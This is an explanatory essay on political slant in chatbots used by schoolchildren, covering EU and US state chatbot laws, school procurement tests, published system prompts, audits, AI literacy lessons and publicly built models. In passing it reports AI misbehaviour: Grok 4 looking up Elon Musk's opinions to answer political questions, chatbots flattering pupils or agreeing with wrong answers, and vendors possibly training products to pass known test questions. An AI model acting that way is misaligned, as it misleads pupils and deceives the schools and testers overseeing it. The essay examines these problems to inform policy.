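Most existing safeguards protect children's safety and privacy. A few deal with flattery or advertising, and hardly any deal with the viewpoint of an answer. Nobody has shown that any of these safeguards reduces slant in the answers pupils get. Schools can probably do more about slant through what they buy and teach than legislators have done so far, though there is little evidence about those methods either.

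### What the laws cover

| Rule | Applies from | What it could do about slant |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI that exploits people's age | February 2025 | Stop manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in education | 2 December 2027 | Reduce discrimination in admissions and marking |
| New York's chatbot law | 1 January 2027 | Stop flattery and answers framed as the chatbot's own opinions |
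| California's chatbot law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Limit flattery, targeted advertising and memory |

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover a toy that talked a six-year-old into a dangerous stunt, but almost certainly not a history summary that slightly shifted readers' views on strikes.

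The Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include AI that decides admissions, marks pupils' work or watches for cheating in exams. The EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (updated October 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for education systems as 2 December 2027.

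Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias that could lead to discrimination. EU law treats political opinion as a ground of discrimination, so a tool that marked down essays for arguing one political side might break the rules. An AI tutor that gave every pupil the same one-sided account would be harder to challenge, because it would treat them all alike.

In the United States, most of the new law comes from the states. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Slides from the law firm FKKS list six kinds of provision common in such legislation, none of which concerns viewpoint: transparency, age checks, content safety, data protection, limits on professional services such as therapy, and liability.

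New York comes closest to a rule on viewpoint. Its law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18. They include answers "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions" and answers that flatter the user (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). The law's definition of "companion" covers any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it seems to include ChatGPT. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

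If a 14-year-old in New York asks a chatbot, "What do you think about votes at 16?", it will therefore have to avoid giving its own opinion. This rule would have prevented one known problem, in which Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views when asked questions of this kind. But the rule is about how an answer is framed. "I think 16-year-olds should have the vote" would break it, while "Votes at 16 strengthen democracy" might not, even though it is just as one-sided and a pupil is less likely to recognise it as an opinion.

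The ban may also be hard to apply. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, as saying that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. One of them bars a chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with a child, which could cause trouble for a product that calls itself a tutor. The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, warned in its memo on an earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that companies might withdraw or restrict educational tools, which would hurt poorer pupils who use them instead of private tutors.

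California's law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and most of it concerns safety. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy, and unlawful discrimination. These categories do not cover a one-sided account of a war.

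The Californian law covers some commercial influence. Companies may not use personal information from a child's conversation to target advertising, but they may show labelled ads for goods the child has expressed an interest in during the same session. A pupil who asks about laptops could see an ad for one. Companies must also keep a chatbot's long-term memory off for children unless a parent turns it on, which should make it harder for the chatbot to adapt to a pupil's politics over several weeks.

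California's rule on flattery is narrower than the version in the July bill, which would have restricted answers that validated users' preferences in order to keep them engaged. The final version restricts "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". It might not apply to a chatbot that agrees with a pupil that 7 × 8 is 54 but doesn't praise the pupil.

Federal law could replace these state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a package a House committee approved earlier in the year includes chatbot rules on transparency, breaks and mental health, so the package wouldn't fill the gap in rules on viewpoint.

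American legislators have a constitutional reason to avoid requiring chatbots to give balanced answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. Courts may treat chatbots differently. In 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Still, a law requiring balanced answers would face a serious challenge, while a ban on sexual messages to children is much easier to defend.

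Ordinary consumer protection law could help when a company breaks a promise. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. If a company promised that advertisers couldn't influence its chatbot's answers and then let them, a state could bring the same kind of case without defining what makes an answer balanced.

### What could a school demand before it buys?

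A school authority can ask for things that a legislature can't easily require, because it is choosing a product for its own pupils. To guard against slant, a contract could include:

- tests on the authority's own history and civics questions, using pupil accounts
- notice of every model change, with time to repeat the tests
- a copy of the system prompt, including any changes
- accounts for outside testers
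- the right to leave without a penalty if the product fails, and to take pupils' records along

The tests matter most because they would measure the answers pupils see. A district could take 100 questions from its syllabus and ask each one ten times. Teachers with different politics could then score a sample of the 1,000 answers without knowing which product they came from. Repeating the test after a model change would show whether the answers were different. The company shouldn't see the questions in advance, or it could train the product to do well on them.

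In Utah, the state education board's AI specialist, Matt Winters, has negotiated privacy agreements and discounted prices with suppliers, which gave rural and poorer districts access to AI tools (Gecker and Bynum (2026), in *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI*). This helps small districts, which have little bargaining power on their own. But these terms cover privacy and price, and no well-known school contract makes payment depend on even-handed answers. American federal agencies now have neutrality terms in their AI contracts, so there is a precedent for requiring them.

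A school district's right to leave a chatbot vendor is useful even when nobody suspects the chatbot's answers are slanted. In 2024, Los Angeles schools switched off Ed, a chatbot they had launched months earlier, after the start-up that built it ran into financial trouble. A district that can export its records and move to another product will also find it easier to act on a bad test result.

A supplier might reasonably object to publishing a tutor's system prompt, because pupils could use it to get around the tutor's refusal to give away answers. The supplier could instead show the prompt in confidence to the school authority and its testers. A bigger problem with relying on purchasing is that it covers only the products a school provides, and most American children who use AI do so on their own devices.

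### What does a published prompt hide?

When Grok's answers shifted in July 2025, published system prompts helped outsiders trace the slant. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps.

A published prompt is only a small part of what produces an answer. Even if it tells a chatbot to give both sides of political questions, the model's training, its web searches, a filter or a homework app's own unpublished instructions can tilt the answer. Nobody could have learned from Grok 4's prompt that the model tended to look up Musk's opinions, because no known instruction told it to.

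Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. They can check this roughly by running that prompt through the company's developer interface and comparing the answers with the live chatbot's. If the answers differ consistently, something else is affecting them, though the comparison won't reveal what.

Outside audits avoid this problem because they test the chatbots' answers directly. Some evidence from another kind of AI suggests that public audits change what companies do. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in photographs. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, all three companies had sharply cut their error rates for this group, with IBM's falling from about 35% to 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the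 first audit had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group.

That comparison covered only five companies, so it can't prove that the publicity caused the improvement. The auditors also had a correct answer for every photograph, whereas a company accused of political slant can reply that its auditor has the wrong idea of balance, and some of its customers will agree.

California's child-safety law requires companies to have independent auditors check their compliance, with the first audits due by 2029, but the full reports will stay confidential and the public will get only a high-level summary. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's July version, describes a process for giving qualified researchers anonymised audit data, but the final law has no such process. Researchers who want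 to test for slant in children's accounts therefore can't rely on these audits and will still have to create accounts themselves or find volunteers.

### Can lessons teach pupils to spot slant?

Many schools now teach pupils to distrust chatbots by showing them mistakes the chatbots make. At a teacher training session in Charleston, South Carolina, in the summer of 2026, the instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a world map. The map labelled Mali as "Mail" and Egypt as "Sopth", Gecker and Bynum report for the Associated Press. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much. The district's course for pupils also shows how a chatbot can confidently cite studies that don't exist, and advises pupils to verify any facts they use in schoolwork.

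These lessons help pupils catch factual errors, but they could mislead them about slant. Pupils who laughed at "Sopth" may conclude that unreliable answers look ridiculous. But a slanted answer can be factually correct, in which case checking each fact would only make pupils more confident in it.

One of the Charleston teachers, Ray Knauer, plans to show his class examples of AI bias as well as errors. He could have pupils ask a chatbot a neutral question about whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, then ask it for the best case for each side. The pupils would list the points from those two cases that are missing from the first answer. This would teach them to look for what an answer leaves out, and it would take one lesson and no special software.

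No published trial seems to have measured whether AI literacy lessons help pupils detect slant in a chatbot's answers. The closest good evidence is about websites. In a 2022 study, Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons on judging online sources with 499 American high-school students. The lessons taught lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about whoever is behind it. Students who took the lessons improved more than those who had their usual classes.

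Lateral reading may work less well on chatbots. A pupil can look up a campaign group and learn who funds it, but learns little about a particular ChatGPT answer from finding out that OpenAI made the chatbot. If the answer leaves out an argument, the pupil also has no claim to look up.

Reading the original source should help pupils detect slant in a summary, because they can notice what it left out. The New York Times' *The lesson of AI literacy class* cites a study by Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research in which students who took notes on a text understood it better than students who had help from a chatbot. The study measured comprehension, so any benefit for detecting slant is an inference.

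A trial of such lessons would need to include some balanced answers, or pupils who had learned to call everything biased would get top marks. This is a risk because warnings that a chatbot is biased have made some adults less willing to accept accurate corrections. Kristina Yamada of Utah's education board suggests telling younger children, "A program can lie," which is easy for a seven-year-old to remember but covers only false statements.

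### Asking several chatbots, or asking the teacher

Asking a second chatbot helps when the two have different slants. A pupil who asked DeepSeek and an American chatbot about Taiwan would probably notice the disagreement straight away. On American politics, the benefit depends on which chatbots the pupil picks. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini would usually have added what GPT-5.5 left out, but a pupil who asked GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek might have taken their agreement as confirmation. Asking one chatbot for the strongest objection to its own answer is often simpler, but the pupil has to remember to do it.

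A teacher who knows the subject can catch omissions that a pupil can't, but has limited time. If 30 pupils each get five 300-word answers, that is 45,000 words, which would take about three hours to read. Teachers can realistically check a sample, or have pupils hand in the chatbot's answer with their essay. Review probably works best for worksheets made with AI, because a teacher can read one carefully before the whole class uses it. Teachers have political views too, and are presumably less likely to notice a slant that matches their own.

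### Would a public model be better?

A school system that distrusts companies could use a model built by a public body. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model that anyone can download, along with its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. A school could keep one version for a year, so nobody could suddenly change its answers. Researchers could also find out whether a slant came from the training text or from later stages of training, which they can't do with the leading commercial models.

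Openness makes slant easier to study but doesn't remove it. Public models are also trained on web text, with any imbalances it contains, and people still choose the examples of good answers. Some downloadable Chinese models have kept their government's restrictions. Public models also tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones, so a school might accept worse help with maths in order to understand better where the history answers come from.

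Some governments share control of school chatbots with a company. South Australia's education department, for example, worked with Microsoft to build EdChat, which runs on OpenAI's models. In an arrangement like this, the department controls the instructions and filters, and the company controls the model. This protects pupils from some commercial pressures, but either party could slant the chatbot's answers.

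The main objection to public models is that they replace a company's influence with a government's. The best evidence that this is a real danger comes from China, where new politics textbooks changed students' attitudes in most of the ways the government wanted. A ministry with its own chatbot could go further by answering each pupil's doubts individually and perhaps recording who raised them. A company at least has rivals, and a pupil can use another chatbot at home.

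Supporters can reply that public funding doesn't have to mean control by ministers. Universities built Apertus, and many democracies pay for broadcasters that criticise the government. This independence lasts only while the government respects it. In Hungary under Viktor Orbán, the public broadcaster came to favour the government heavily. A country with independent universities and courts could reasonably try a publicly funded model, but where those are missing, a foreign company's chatbot may well be less slanted.

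### Who should decide what counts as fair?

Companies know their models best and can correct a fault within days. They also sell to people of all political views, which gives them a reason to avoid obvious partisanship. The objection is that nobody elected them and that they try to shape the rules that apply to them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products. California's law builds on a ballot proposal that OpenAI and Common Sense Media drew up together, then dropped after critics objected. Common Sense has severely criticized chatbots, including OpenAI's, so the proposal didn't simply reflect what OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI still had an early say in its own regulation.

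Governments can compel companies to act, and voters can remove governments. Most governments already set the curriculum, so it would be odd to give them no say over the chatbots that teach it. Critics reply that governments are parties to many of the disputes pupils ask about. China's law and the American order against "woke AI" differ greatly in force, but in both cases officials named the ideas they disliked.

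Teachers know the pupils and the subject, and many already work under professional or legal duties to be impartial. They can also tailor their response to a particular essay, which isn't possible with a general rule. But two teachers at the same school may disagree about which questions are open, and parents who distrust schools won't be reassured by having teachers in charge.

The argument for giving parents control is that they are responsible for bringing up their children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours parental controls, industry standards and narrow safeguards over age checks and broad restrictions on content. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) sets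 out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to that federal bill. But parents can't inspect a model any better than schools can, and some would use their control to keep a child from hearing opposing views, which a 16-year-old has an interest in hearing whatever the parents think.

For chatbots that schools provide, the authority responsible for the curriculum has the best claim to set the standard, as long as someone independent tests them. For chatbots that children use at home, a government could require companies to give outside testers access without itself dictating the chatbots' answers. If the testers published the answers they collected, a teachers' union and a conservative parents' group could each score the same answers by its own idea of fairness.
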